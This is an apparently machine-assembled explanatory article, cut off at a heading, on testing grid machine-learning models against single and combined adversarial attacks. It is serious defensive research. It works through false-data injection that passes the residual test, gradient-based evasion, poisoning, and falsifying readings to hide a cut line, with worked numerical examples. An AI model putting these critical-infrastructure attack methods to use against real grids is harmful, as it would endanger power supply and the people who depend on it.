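# Testing machine learning in power grids against combined adversarial attacks

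## Machine learning on the grid and the ways to attack it

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of an engineer writing it. Power grid operators and researchers use it to forecast demand and renewable output, flag false measurements and electricity theft, judge whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, and recommend switching actions. A model's output depends on its data, so an intruder who can change the data can change the output. To measure this danger, adversarial testers attack the model on purpose and record how often and how badly it fails.

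Most published tests use one attack method at a time, but an intruder can mount a combined attack, which uses two or more methods together or in sequence. Specialists disagree about how to test for this. Some would test each method thoroughly on its own, others would test the combinations, and others would start from the access a real intruder could gain.

### From the substation to the control room

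Sensors in substations, where lines and transformers meet, measure voltage, current and power flow. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes how a remote terminal unit collects the sensor signals, converts them to digital form and transmits them to the central system. The unit also carries out the commands that the central system sends back. Operators use this central system, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), to monitor and control the grid. Phasor measurement units record voltage, current and frequency in finer detail. Smart meters report customers' consumption to the utility over a separate two-way network.

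Kundur, in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, describes the programs that usually process raw readings before an operator acts on them. A topology processor uses the breaker positions to determine how the grid is currently wired. State estimation uses the wiring and the measurements to compute the voltages and phase angles across the grid. The phase angle is the timing offset of the alternating voltage at one point relative to another, and differences in angle drive power along the lines. Contingency analysis then checks whether the grid would survive the loss of a component. If it would not, an optimisation program looks for preventive action.

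Learned models are used at different points along this path. A false-data detector runs alongside state estimation and uses the same measurements. Forecasting models take in weather and past demand, and operators use the forecasts to schedule generation. Stability models support contingency analysis by quickly approximating the moments after a fault, which are slow to simulate. Switching agents come last because they need data on how heavily each line is loaded. Theft detectors are on the smart-meter path and compare a customer's reported consumption with known patterns. One corrupted reading near the start of the path can therefore affect several models.

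### Deployed, on trial and on paper

Forecasting is the furthest along of the grid's uses of machine learning. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT runs. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, update every hour, and average the results of several machine learning models.

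Utilities also predict equipment failure. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, gives the example of Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure. The report cites 536 prevented outages, a figure that comes from company and trade-press announcements, not from the laboratory's own measurements.

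Machine learning for detecting bad data is at an earlier stage. Stewart and colleagues report that many control centres already run analytics on phasor measurements to detect oscillations and other events, but that machine learning for the same job is still being explored. ERCOT lists detecting abnormal telemetry only as a potential use. It is developing a related tool to find errors in real-time market prices. Most of those errors came from wrong input data to the dispatch software, and the current rule-based check could miss some for more than six months, even though no attacker was trying to hide them.

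Machine learning for stability assessment has moved beyond research papers, though it is hard to say how far. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, cite a decision-tree toolbox from the European iTesla project and a similar method that engineers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. Neither example shows routine use. ERCOT's review mentions stability assessment and theft detection only in a general list of possible applications. This is weak evidence that theft detection is not in routine use, because a distribution utility would run the detector rather than a transmission operator like ERCOT.

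The gap between research and practice is greatest for switching. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by disconnecting a branch, or by splitting a substation so that some of its lines connect to one busbar (the conductor that joins them) and the rest to another. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes GridOptions, from the transmission operator TenneT, as a real-world tool that suggests such changes, but calls operators' use of switching minimal.

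*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program that proposes switching actions to grid operators. At the two European operators involved in the work, staff choose the switching by hand, from experience. In Germany this stage typically takes about 45 minutes. The program returns checked proposals in under 15 minutes, and planners at both companies are evaluating it. It is a genetic algorithm, which mutates candidate solutions at random and keeps the better ones, so it has no training data for an intruder to corrupt.

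Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards during a training phase, and the published results for switching come from simulation. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained agents on a standard test grid with 14 substations. An agent that did nothing kept the grid running for 10.5 percent of an 8,064-step scenario, while their best agent reached an average peak of 98.43 percent. Agents learned fastest when line loads were their only input. This saves computation, but it leaves the agent with no other kind of measurement to check a false one against. For now, the realistic failure in a control room is a bad recommendation that a person still has to accept.

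### State estimation and the attack that the residual test misses

Control rooms had a defence against bad measurements long before anyone proposed a learned detector, and its weakness explains much of the interest in learned ones. In its simplest form, state estimation rests on a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, x is the list of n unknown state variables (the phase angles), and e is the measurement errors. The matrix H maps any state to the readings it should produce. The grid's wiring and line impedances determine the entries of H. The linear form is an approximation that covers only real power. The full equations are nonlinear and slower to solve.

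There are more measurements than unknowns, and because of the errors no state fits all of them exactly. The estimator picks the state that minimises the squared mismatch, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that holds one over the error variance of each meter. Bad data detection computes the residual, z − Hx̂, the actual readings minus those the estimated state implies. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm. When meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's error variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an engineer can set τ to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

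A small grid shows the weakness. Three substations form a triangle, with identical lines between them and a flow meter on each line. Let x₂ and x₃ be the angles by which substations 2 and 3 lag behind substation 1, scaled so that a difference of one drives 1 MW along a line. Meter A, on the line from 1 to 2, should read x₂; meter B, from 1 to 3, should read x₃; and meter C, from 2 to 3, should read x₃ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose each meter has a standard error of 1 MW. Three measurements and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent gives τ = 1.96.

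| Case | Readings A, B, C | Estimate of x₂, x₃ | Residual | Length | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50, 80, 33 | 49, 81 | 1, −1, 1 | 1.73 | No |
| Attacker adds 12 to A | 62, 80, 33 | 57, 85 | 5, −5, 5 | 8.66 | Yes |
| Attacker adds 12 to A and subtracts 12 from C | 62, 80, 21 | 61, 81 | 1, −1, 1 | 1.73 | No |

Changing meter A alone makes it disagree with the other two, and the residual grows fivefold. In the last row, the attacker adds the vector a = (12, 0, −12), which equals Hc for c = (12, 0). A real shift of 12 in x₂ would change the readings in the same way, so the estimate of x₂ moves by exactly 12 and the residual stays the same. If the line from 1 to 2 had a limit of 55 MW, the control room would show an overload that does not exist.

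Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same holds for any grid under the linear model. If a = Hc, the estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

Readings that passed the residual test before the attack therefore still pass it afterward, whatever c the attacker chose. Engineers had already developed methods for finding several related bad measurements at once, but those methods also failed because they relied on the same test to detect a problem.

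Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know H, which is generally hard to obtain, and must alter the readings before the estimator uses them. But the number of meters involved can be small. In simulations on a standard grid of 300 buses (network nodes), planting a chosen error in one state variable in most cases required altering readings from 10 of the 1,122 meters.

A learned detector can train on the grid's history and, without relying on the residual, flag a combination of readings that obeys the physics but is unusual for the hour or season. It may learn only the normal pattern or learn from labelled examples of attacks, but in both cases attackers can target the detector itself.

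### The families of attack

Replacing readings with invented values, as in the triangle, is false data injection. The other families of attack differ in what the attacker needs and what the attack changes.

| Family | What the attacker needs | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Control of meters or of the link that carries their readings; H as well, to pass the residual test | The measurements, and through them the estimated state |
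| Evasion | A way to alter a trained model's input, and some idea of how the model responds | The input; the model stays as it was |
| Poisoning | A way into the training data or its labels before the operator trains or retrains | The model |
| Availability attack | A way to block or delay traffic or to silence a device | Which measurements and commands arrive, and when |
| Model copying | A way to submit inputs and observe outputs | Nothing on the grid; the attacker gains knowledge of the model |
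| Physical attack | Reach to a line, a transformer or a sensor | The grid itself, or the quantity that a sensor registers |

For evasion, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, give the standard formula. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the input x that makes the model's error as large as possible:

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

L is the loss (a measure of error), θ the model's parameters and y the output. Their review includes an attack on load forecasting through the weather data that the forecasting program fetches from an outside service. A temperature error of one degree can cause a large forecast error. A forecast that is too high wastes money on unneeded generators, and one that is too low can force the operator to cut off customers. Other studies in the review use artificially generated low readings to evade theft detectors, or get invented measurements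 past a learned false-data detector.

Poisoning is harder to compute, because the attacker has to anticipate the training. Zhang and colleagues write it as two nested problems. The operator chooses parameters θ* that minimise the training loss on the genuine data plus the poisoned samples, and the attacker chooses those samples so that the model with these parameters performs as badly as possible on later data. The attacker can poison the data by flipping labels or altering readings. Researchers have poisoned load forecasts, theft detectors and event classifiers. Agah and colleagues still find far fewer studies of poisoning than of evasion, which they attribute to a common assumption that the training process is secure.

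These families overlap more than they appear to in the table. If an intruder falsifies a meter reading that feeds the state estimator, the attack is false data injection. If a trained detector misjudges the same reading, the attack is also evasion. If the utility archives the reading and later retrains the detector on it, the attack becomes poisoning. Two papers can give the same act different names, and the number of "methods" in a combined attack depends partly on how the researcher defines each one.

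Evasion on a grid also differs from the better-known attacks on image classifiers, in which the altered picture only has to look normal to a person. Altered grid data must get past both the operator and the installed detectors, and Zhang and colleagues add that the laws of physics and the structure of the network restrict it further. In the triangle, a change that gets past a learned detector is of little use if the residual test flags it. An attack that ignores these limits will seem more effective in a study than it could be on a real grid.

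### Threat model and attack budget

A test result means little without a threat model, which states the assumed attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Liu and colleagues give a clear one. Their attacker knows H and aims to cause either any error in the estimate or a specific error in chosen variables. They consider two scenarios. In the first, the attacker can reach only certain meters because the rest are physically protected. In the second, the attacker can compromise any meters, up to a limit of k.

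An attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box or black-box. Agah and colleagues call an attack white-box if the intruder knows the original data set and black-box if the intruder has to estimate it. Elsewhere in machine learning, the terms more often refer to the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker may know the data but not the model, or the reverse, so a tester does better to list what the attacker knows than to rely on the label. Model copying further weakens the distinction, because with enough queries a black-box attacker can build an approximate copy of the model and then attack the copy with full knowledge of it.

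The limit of k meters is an attack budget, a cap on what the attacker may change. Small differences in the budget can decide the outcome. In the triangle, no change to a single meter has the form Hc, so an attacker limited to one meter risks an alarm with any sizeable change, while access to any two meters allows an undetectable change of any size. The natural unit of the budget differs for each family of attack: the size of the alteration for evasion, the share of corrupted samples for poisoning, the length of the outage for an availability attack, and the number of queries for copying. There is no obvious way to convert between poisoned samples and minutes of delay, so anyone who compares a combined attack with a single one has to choose a conversion.

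### Three meanings of "combined"

Researchers use "combined" for three different arrangements, and a score for one of them does not carry over to the others.

A pooled test covers several attack methods but applies only one to each sample. To test a false-data detector, a researcher might collect a thousand snapshots of grid measurements with injected values, a thousand with evasion noise and a thousand with missing readings, then report the detector's accuracy on all three thousand. The score reflects how many kinds of attack the detector can recognise when each occurs alone.

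In a simultaneous attack, two or more methods hit the same system at the same moment. In the triangle example, suppose the attacker blocks meter C and at the same time adds 12 to meter A. The estimator now has two readings, 62 and 80, for two unknowns, so it fits them perfectly and the residual is zero. Blocking C alone would have done almost no harm, since the estimate would have been (50, 80) instead of (49, 81), and the false reading alone would have set off the alarm. The damage comes from an interaction, which is the difference between a combined attack's effect and the sum of its methods' separate effects. The example makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because a real control room would notice that a meter had stopped reporting and a real grid has more than one spare measurement.

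A chained attack is a sequence in which one step makes the next possible or more effective. An intruder could query a load-forecasting model until they can build a usable copy, use the copy to find which false temperatures distort the forecast most, and then tamper with the weather feed. A customer could evade a theft detector by under-reporting electricity use slightly for months, waiting for the utility to retrain the detector on those readings, and under-reporting heavily once it classifies low readings as normal. The steps may be weeks apart, so a test that attacks one snapshot of the grid at a time cannot reproduce the sequence.

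Papers use different terms for combined attacks. Zibaeirad and colleagues, for instance, write of "coordinated attacks", which use several strategies against different parts of the grid to increase the harm. That description covers simultaneous and chained attacks but not pooled tests. Where a paper does not define its term, readers can usually work out the meaning from the test data by checking whether any single sample combines more than one method and whether a later step uses anything an earlier step produced.

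## The case for testing one attack at a time

Testing one attack method at a time is somewhat less realistic, because a real intruder can mix methods. But it lets the tester identify which weakness caused a failure, compare systems, and put all the available effort into making that one attack as strong as possible. On this view, a good score against a mixture of weak attacks gives false assurance, because the model was never tested against a strong one.

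### Cause, comparison and strength

Suppose a false-data detector normally catches 95 percent of injected values, but only 60 percent when a test combines small changes meant to evade detection with missing readings. An engineer cannot tell from the combined result which attack caused the drop, and so cannot choose a repair. Retraining the detector on altered samples might help if the cause was evasion, but if it was missing readings, the detector needs a better way to fill them in. Testing each attack separately would identify the cause, provided the two do not interact.

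A single attack also has a budget measured in one unit, whereas a mixture of methods has no common unit. With a single attack, the tester can raise the budget step by step, plot the model's error at each level, and compare two models at the same level.

The argument about strength rests on what a test can establish. The quantity of interest is the score under the worst attack that the budget allows:

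worst-case score = minimum of score(a) over all attacks a within the budget

Any test tries only some of those attacks, so apart from sampling error it can overstate a model's robustness but never understate it. Failure under a weak attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a pass is little evidence that it is robust. Adding more weak attacks may not help, because they can all miss the same flaw. For example, a detector might catch 95 percent of samples with random noise, 95 percent with missing readings, and 20 percent with carefully optimised changes. A pooled test of noise and missing readings would give 95 percent. If the test had equal numbers of all three types, the average would be 70 percent, which still looks tolerable, but the detector would miss 80 percent of samples from an intruder who used only optimised changes.

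### From one gradient step to an adaptive attack

A model may have hundreds of inputs, and an attacker cannot try every possible change to them. The gradient offers a short cut. It is a list with one number for each input, and that number is the rate at which the model's error L rises as the input rises. The one-step gradient-sign attack moves every input by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

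x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If three readings have gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first and third readings and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The error rises by about 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.26. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and half of those changes reduce the error. Random noise is therefore a weaker test of a model than the gradient-sign attack, which, for n readings with equally steep gradients, moves the error about √n times as far as a typical random change, or ten times as far for 100 readings.

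This arithmetic treats the error as a straight-line function of the inputs. In a neural network the slope varies from point to point, so one long step can overshoot. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes several short steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))]

The operation Π moves any reading that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker can change each reading by only as much as before, but chooses the changes more effectively.

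In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) ran both forms of attack against a learning agent that controls voltage on a simulated distribution network. Each attack could shift a voltage reading by at most 0.1, on a scale where normal voltage is 1. The iterated attack took 20 steps.

| | No attack | One-step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
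| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Share of changes at the full 0.1 | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

The iterated attack caused about 80 percent more voltage violations, although more than half of its changes stayed inside the limit. The one-step attack nevertheless reduced the agent's reward more. Reward also depends on power losses and on how often the agent operates its devices. What counts as "full strength" therefore depends on how harm is measured, and testing only the supposedly stronger attack would have understated the loss of reward.

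Both formulas need the model's gradient, which an outsider does not have. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, estimate it from queries alone. The attacker nudges input i up and down by a small amount h and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a one in position i. Each step takes two queries per input, and the estimate can be rough because the attack uses only its sign. By changing the demand and renewable generation figures by no more than 5 percent, the attackers made a voltage-control agent push the grid beyond its safe range by more than three times as much as conventional model-based control did.

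Even an iterated attack can be too weak if the tester ignores the defence. Suppose an engineer rounds every reading to a whole megawatt before it enters the model. Tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither formula moves the input. The model seems robust, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can raise a reading from 50.4 to 50.6 megawatts and shift the model's input by a full megawatt.

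An attack designed with such knowledge is an adaptive attack. If the defence is a detector that raises an alarm when its score D exceeds a threshold τ, the attacker builds the detector into the problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and D(x + δ) ≤ τ

Liu and colleagues designed their false data injection around the residual test, so it was adaptive in this sense. Research in other fields also commonly assumes that the attacker knows the defence. *PIPETTE* (2026), on attacks against language-model agents, assumes the attacker knows the agent's architecture, its input format and the defence. This is a harsh assumption, but an operator who drops it is relying on the defence staying secret.

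An adaptive attacker can also be a learning agent that trains against the defence. *ROAM* (2026) describes one on simulated grids, where two defenders use moving target defence, which keeps changing the system so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. Against the trained attacker, the defenders mostly kept their ranking from the standard evaluation. But the standard evaluation had overstated their performance on one measure, abbreviated EDR, which worsened by a factor of 2.6 for one defender on a 14-bus grid and 1.9 for the other on a 57-bus grid.

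### Early demonstrations on grid models

Research on single attacks against grid models goes back at least to *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018). The attacker in that paper has no access to the operator's model, so it trains a substitute on similar data, works out harmful changes for the substitute, and feeds the altered data to the real model. The method resembles the one-step attack, but it adds a multiple of the gradient itself instead of its sign. It also has a second limit, γ, on the share of inputs that the attacker may change.

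One target was a neural network that sorts voltage waveforms into normal signals and three kinds of disturbance. It classified 97.5 percent of clean signals correctly, but its accuracy fell to 67.5 percent when the attacker changed 40 percent of the entries in each signal at a noise level ε of 0.1. That means about a third of the altered signals were misclassified, which does not match the figure of more than 70 percent in the paper's introduction.

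The other target was a model that forecast the energy use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle from data such as temperature settings and occupancy. The attacker could change 10 percent of the inputs.

| Noise level ε | Average change in temperature data | Average change in occupancy data | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
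| 0.03 | 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 0.05 | 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

Testing a single attack makes a curve like this possible. The smallest amount of noise multiplied the error by almost five, and tripling the noise then added less than six percentage points. Limiting the size of the noise would therefore be a poor defence unless the limit were very tight. The experiment covered one week in one simulated building, without any check for bad data, so the percentages do not carry over to a utility's forecasts. But a crude, single-step attack through a substitute model was enough to show that the forecasting model was fragile.

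### Grid2Op and its built-in opponent

A switching agent makes thousands of decisions in a row, each of which changes the grid for the next, whereas a forecast or a waveform label is a single output. Researchers mostly test these agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to draw machine learning researchers to the problem (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). At each five-minute step, the agent observes the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new power flows. If the agent does not relieve an overloaded line within a few steps, the line disconnects and its power shifts to other lines. If the failures spread, the episode ends in a blackout.

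Competitors chose their own inputs and sets of actions, which made their methods hard to compare. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a standard set of 39 tasks on top of Grid2Op, with help from grid operators. Some tasks include an "opponent" that disconnects a random line without warning. A later benchmark, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), covers grids that several agents run together.

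The opponent represents both storms and sabotage, but choosing lines at random is a poor model of sabotage. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the random opponent with an attacker that used reinforcement learning to choose which line to cut. Cutting lines was its only method of attack, and it was allowed one attack every 50 steps, on only about a sixth of the lines. They also retrained the winning agent from a 2020 competition against different attackers to see which training helped. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a possible 864, on a grid of 36 substations.

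| Attacker in the agent's extra training | Tested against random attacker | Tested against random attacker that favours loaded lines | Tested against learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Learned | 308 | 419 | 333 |

A tester who used only the load-favouring random attacker would report that training on random cuts tripled the agent's survival, from 44 steps to 141. The same training brought no benefit against the learned attacker. Survival went from 46 steps to 24, though the margins of error are too wide to call that a decline. Every attacker in the table uses the same method, so the difference comes from how well each one chooses its target.

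In the study, attacks also reversed the order of two agents ranked by survival time. Without an attack, the competition winner survived 790 steps and the third-placed agent 451. When each faced an attacker trained against it, the winner survived 18 steps and the third-placed agent 186. For anyone worried about sabotage, the benchmark had ranked the two agents in the wrong order. The reward scores, which also count operating costs, do not all show this reversal. Against the attacker trained on the third-placed agent, the two agents earned almost the same reward.

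Another weakness of a fixed opponent is that the agent can learn its behaviour. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered a controller in the 2026 edition of the competition, on a 118-bus grid. The opponent attacks three regions separately and is more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, but it cancels an attack if any of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region. Over 764 scenarios, the opponent carried out 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers turned this tactic off.

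They acknowledge that the numbers measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. The controller completed 706 scenarios with the trick and 679 without it, so the trick accounts for a small part of its success. But a real attacker could cut a different line and exploit the fact that the controller had given up spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues call for tests with simulated attackers that have explicit goals, information and resources, and that adapt their timing and targets.

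### Three attackers on the 14-bus grid

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) falsified what the agent sees rather than changing the grid itself, as cutting a line would. The simulator continues from the true state while the agent acts on a false one, so any damage comes through the agent's decisions. The paper starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not give a detailed method for measuring robustness.

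The researchers attacked a switching agent on Grid2Op's 14-bus system, a small grid with 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. *RL2Grid* includes this grid without an opponent, so an agent's ordinary score on it reflects no attack. The researchers ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated operation, and tested the agent against three attackers. One altered the readings at random. Another followed the gradient, building on the query method of Chen, Arnold and colleagues. The third was itself a reinforcement-learning agent that learned to disrupt the switching agent.

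The study separates robustness from resilience. Robustness is the ability to keep performing while the input is false, and the researchers measure it by how stable the agent remains and how much reward it loses. Resilience is the ability to recover after performance has dropped. Plotting an agent's reward with and without the attack shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a normal step earns 1 point. One agent drops to 0.5 and returns to normal after 10 steps, while another drops to 0.9 and stays there for 50. Both lose 5 points, the area between the two curves, but the first recovers five times as fast. On a grid, the deep, short dip may trip a line, while the shallow, long one mostly costs money, so the total loss alone would leave out a difference that matters to an operator.

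Under the random and gradient-based attackers, reward and survival mostly stayed above 90 percent of normal. Under the learned attacker, all three of the study's headline metrics fell below 30 percent. For an agent that normally lasts the full four weeks, 30 percent survival means a blackout after just over eight days. An agent earns nothing more once the grid has collapsed, so the metrics are linked, and their falling together is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Still, the gap between 90 and 30 percent is far too large to attribute to chance in 35 episodes. That number of episodes is too few to rule out smaller effects, since even an agent that survived all 35 could have a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

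To supporters of single-attack testing, this looks like ideal evidence. A tester who had stopped after two attackers, one of them gradient-based, would have certified the agent as robust. The third attacker was a stronger test of the same agent.

### Timing, zeros and very large values

Unlike the gradient-based attacker, the learned attacker chose when to attack and could change a reading in ways that a small gradient step cannot, such as replacing it with zero or a very large number. Its gradient option was only the one-step form, so a better gradient attack does not explain its success. Because it mixed methods during an episode, it was in effect a combined attack, and its result is not clear evidence for testing one method at a time.

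Two things changed at once, and the study has results for only two of the four possible arrangements:

| | Gradient changes only | Gradient changes, zeros and very large values |
|---|---|---|
| Timing not learned | Reward and survival mostly above 90% of normal | Not tested |
| Timing learned | Not tested | All three headline metrics below 30% of normal |

If an attacker that used learned timing but only gradient changes also pushed the agent below 30 percent, timing would explain the collapse, and a strong single attack would have been enough. If it did not, the extra methods would be responsible. Researchers who favor single-attack tests want to isolate the cause, and by that standard the untested cases are the most useful experiments left to run.

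Learning where to strike can make an attacker much more damaging even if it uses only one method, but the gain varies. Pan and colleagues' attacker could only cut lines, with a fixed minimum gap between strikes. One competition winner lasted 7 steps against it and over 100 against either random attacker. The other winner on the 36-substation grid lasted 35 steps against it and 44 to 55 against the random attackers, a small difference because random cuts were already enough to bring the grid down. But cutting lines is a different attack from falsifying readings.

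*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes learned attackers that falsify the readings sent to a wind farm's controller. In one case, the attacker changed the rear turbine's power reading to zero. In the worst case, two of the controllers produced 32 and 39 percent less power than a baseline, while a third, trained in alternation with increasingly strong attackers, produced 8 percent more. A learned attacker that is free to choose its false values may therefore choose zero, and Tjhay and colleagues' attacker may have done the same.

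The blunt options also fit poorly within the attack budget, the limit on the size of each change that makes two gradient attacks comparable. A very large number exceeds that limit. A control room would probably catch it too, since a simple range check would reject a line flow many times the line's capacity and the residual test would flag a reading inconsistent with those around it. A zero is harder to dismiss, because a line that is out of service does carry no power, and failed sensors often report zero without any attacker. If an agent collapses when it receives a zero, that fault is worth repairing whether or not an attacker sent the zero.

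Later work on Grid2Op does not appear to include the missing tests. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes an adversarial opponent only on the 118-bus grid and tests the 14-bus grid without one. The 2026 competition used a single fixed opponent that cuts lines. An earlier study, *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), pairs a grid agent with an opponent agent, but uses them to screen for dangerous losses of several components at once, not to separate the effects of different attack methods. Until someone reruns the learned attacker with one method at a time, its result supports strong, adaptive testing in general but does not show how much more damage a mixture can do than the strongest single attack.

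## The case for testing attacks together

An intruder inside a utility's network has no reason to use only one method. In *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation*, Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) assume that advanced attacks "pursue maximized impact at minimized costs and detectability". Supporters of combined tests apply the same assumption to machine learning and expect the attacker to choose whatever mixture of methods takes the least effort and is hardest to notice. A model that passes a separate test for each method may therefore still fail against several at once.

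Part of the argument is simple logic. Let score(a, b) be the model's score when the attacker makes change a by one method and change b by another, with 0 for no change. Separate tests look for the worst a with b = 0 and the worst b with a = 0. A real attacker can choose any pair, and those two cases are among the pairs, so

min over (a, b) of score(a, b) ≤ the smaller of min over a of score(a, 0) and min over b of score(0, b)

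This holds even if the attacker has to divide one budget between the methods, because the attacker can still spend all of it on one. But the two sides may be equal, in which case a combined test reveals nothing new. Supporters expect a gap because one method can make another more effective. It can hide the other method, weaken the model before the other exploits it, or supply information the other needs. A method that uses little of the budget can also replace part of one that uses more.

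### Blocking a reading instead of falsifying it

False data injection becomes harder as the number of meters grows. To shift the estimated angle of one substation without raising an alarm, the attacker normally has to falsify every reading that depends on that angle. If the attacker blocks some of those readings instead, the estimator drops the matching rows of H. The changes to the remaining readings still have the form Hc for the shorter matrix, so the residual test still doesn't detect the attack.

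Suppose ten readings depend on the angle, and blocking a reading takes one unit of effort while falsifying it takes five. Falsifying all ten takes 50 units, while falsifying three and blocking seven takes 22. The attacker cannot block all ten, because the estimator could not compute the angle without any of them, and the false value would never reach the control room.

The price ratio is invented, but few would dispute which attack is cheaper. *A Deep Learning based Detection Method for Combined Integrity-Availability Cyber Attacks* (2020) describes false data injection as "intensive and costly" and an availability attack as much cheaper, since it is easy to make a sensor fail. Pan, Teixeira and colleagues found that combining the two can succeed with fewer resources than false data alone. The combination also helped attackers with imperfect knowledge of the grid model get past bad data detection.

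Some researchers go further and assume that the attacker uses no false values at all. In *AdaptoNet* (2026), the attacker blocks measurements and disconnects a line, on the grounds that inventing values that obey the physics takes too much computation. This claim seems too strong for the linear model, where an attacker who knows H needs only one matrix multiplication, but it is more plausible for the full nonlinear equations.

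The control room can see when data is blocked and fill the gaps with estimated values, but the error in the estimated state can grow if the blocking continues.

### False readings that hide a cut line

In a coordinated cyber-physical attack, the attacker damages the grid and falsifies measurements to hide the damage. Suppose that in the triangle grid, with no meter noise, substation 1 generates 130 MW, substation 2 uses 20 MW and substation 3 uses 110 MW. The attacker disconnects the line from 1 to 3, so all the power for substation 3 must now pass through substation 2. The attacker also falsifies the reported breaker position, so the control room still uses the old H.

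| Case | Readings A, B, C | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 50, 80, 30 | 0 | No |
| Line 1–3 cut, true readings | 130, 0, 110 | 139 | Yes |
| Line 1–3 cut, meter B falsified | 130, 240, 110 | 0 | No |
| Line 1–3 cut, all meters falsified | 50, 80, 30 | 0 | No |

One false reading is enough to keep the alarm from going off. On an intact triangle, an attacker who controlled only one meter could not make a sizeable change without being detected. A tester who injects false data only into readings from an intact grid would never produce the case in the third row.

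A trustworthy meter on the generator would expose that case, because it shows substation 1 sending out 370 MW when its generator produces 130. The fourth case matches the generator meter and makes the grid look normal while the line from 1 to 2 carries more than twice its usual load, but it is harder to arrange. *Localization of Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids Using Moving Target Defense* (2022) notes that such a full attack may require complete knowledge of the network and false data in every measurement. Zibaeirad and colleagues describe an easier method, in which the attacker records normal readings beforehand and replays them after the physical attack. This works only while demand stays close to its level during the recording.

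Hiding a cut line does harm when the control room acts on the false data. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022) describes the sequence. The attacker cuts a line, the false readings lead to a wrong state estimate, and the dispatch program uses that estimate to set the generators' output. The new output overloads a line that seemed to have spare capacity, and the line trips. The attack can also misdirect repairs. In *Local Cyber-Physical Attack for Masking Line Outage and Topology Attack* (2018), Chung, Li and colleagues designed false data that makes the control room see an outage on a different line nearby, leaving the real fault unattended.

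### Poisoning before evasion

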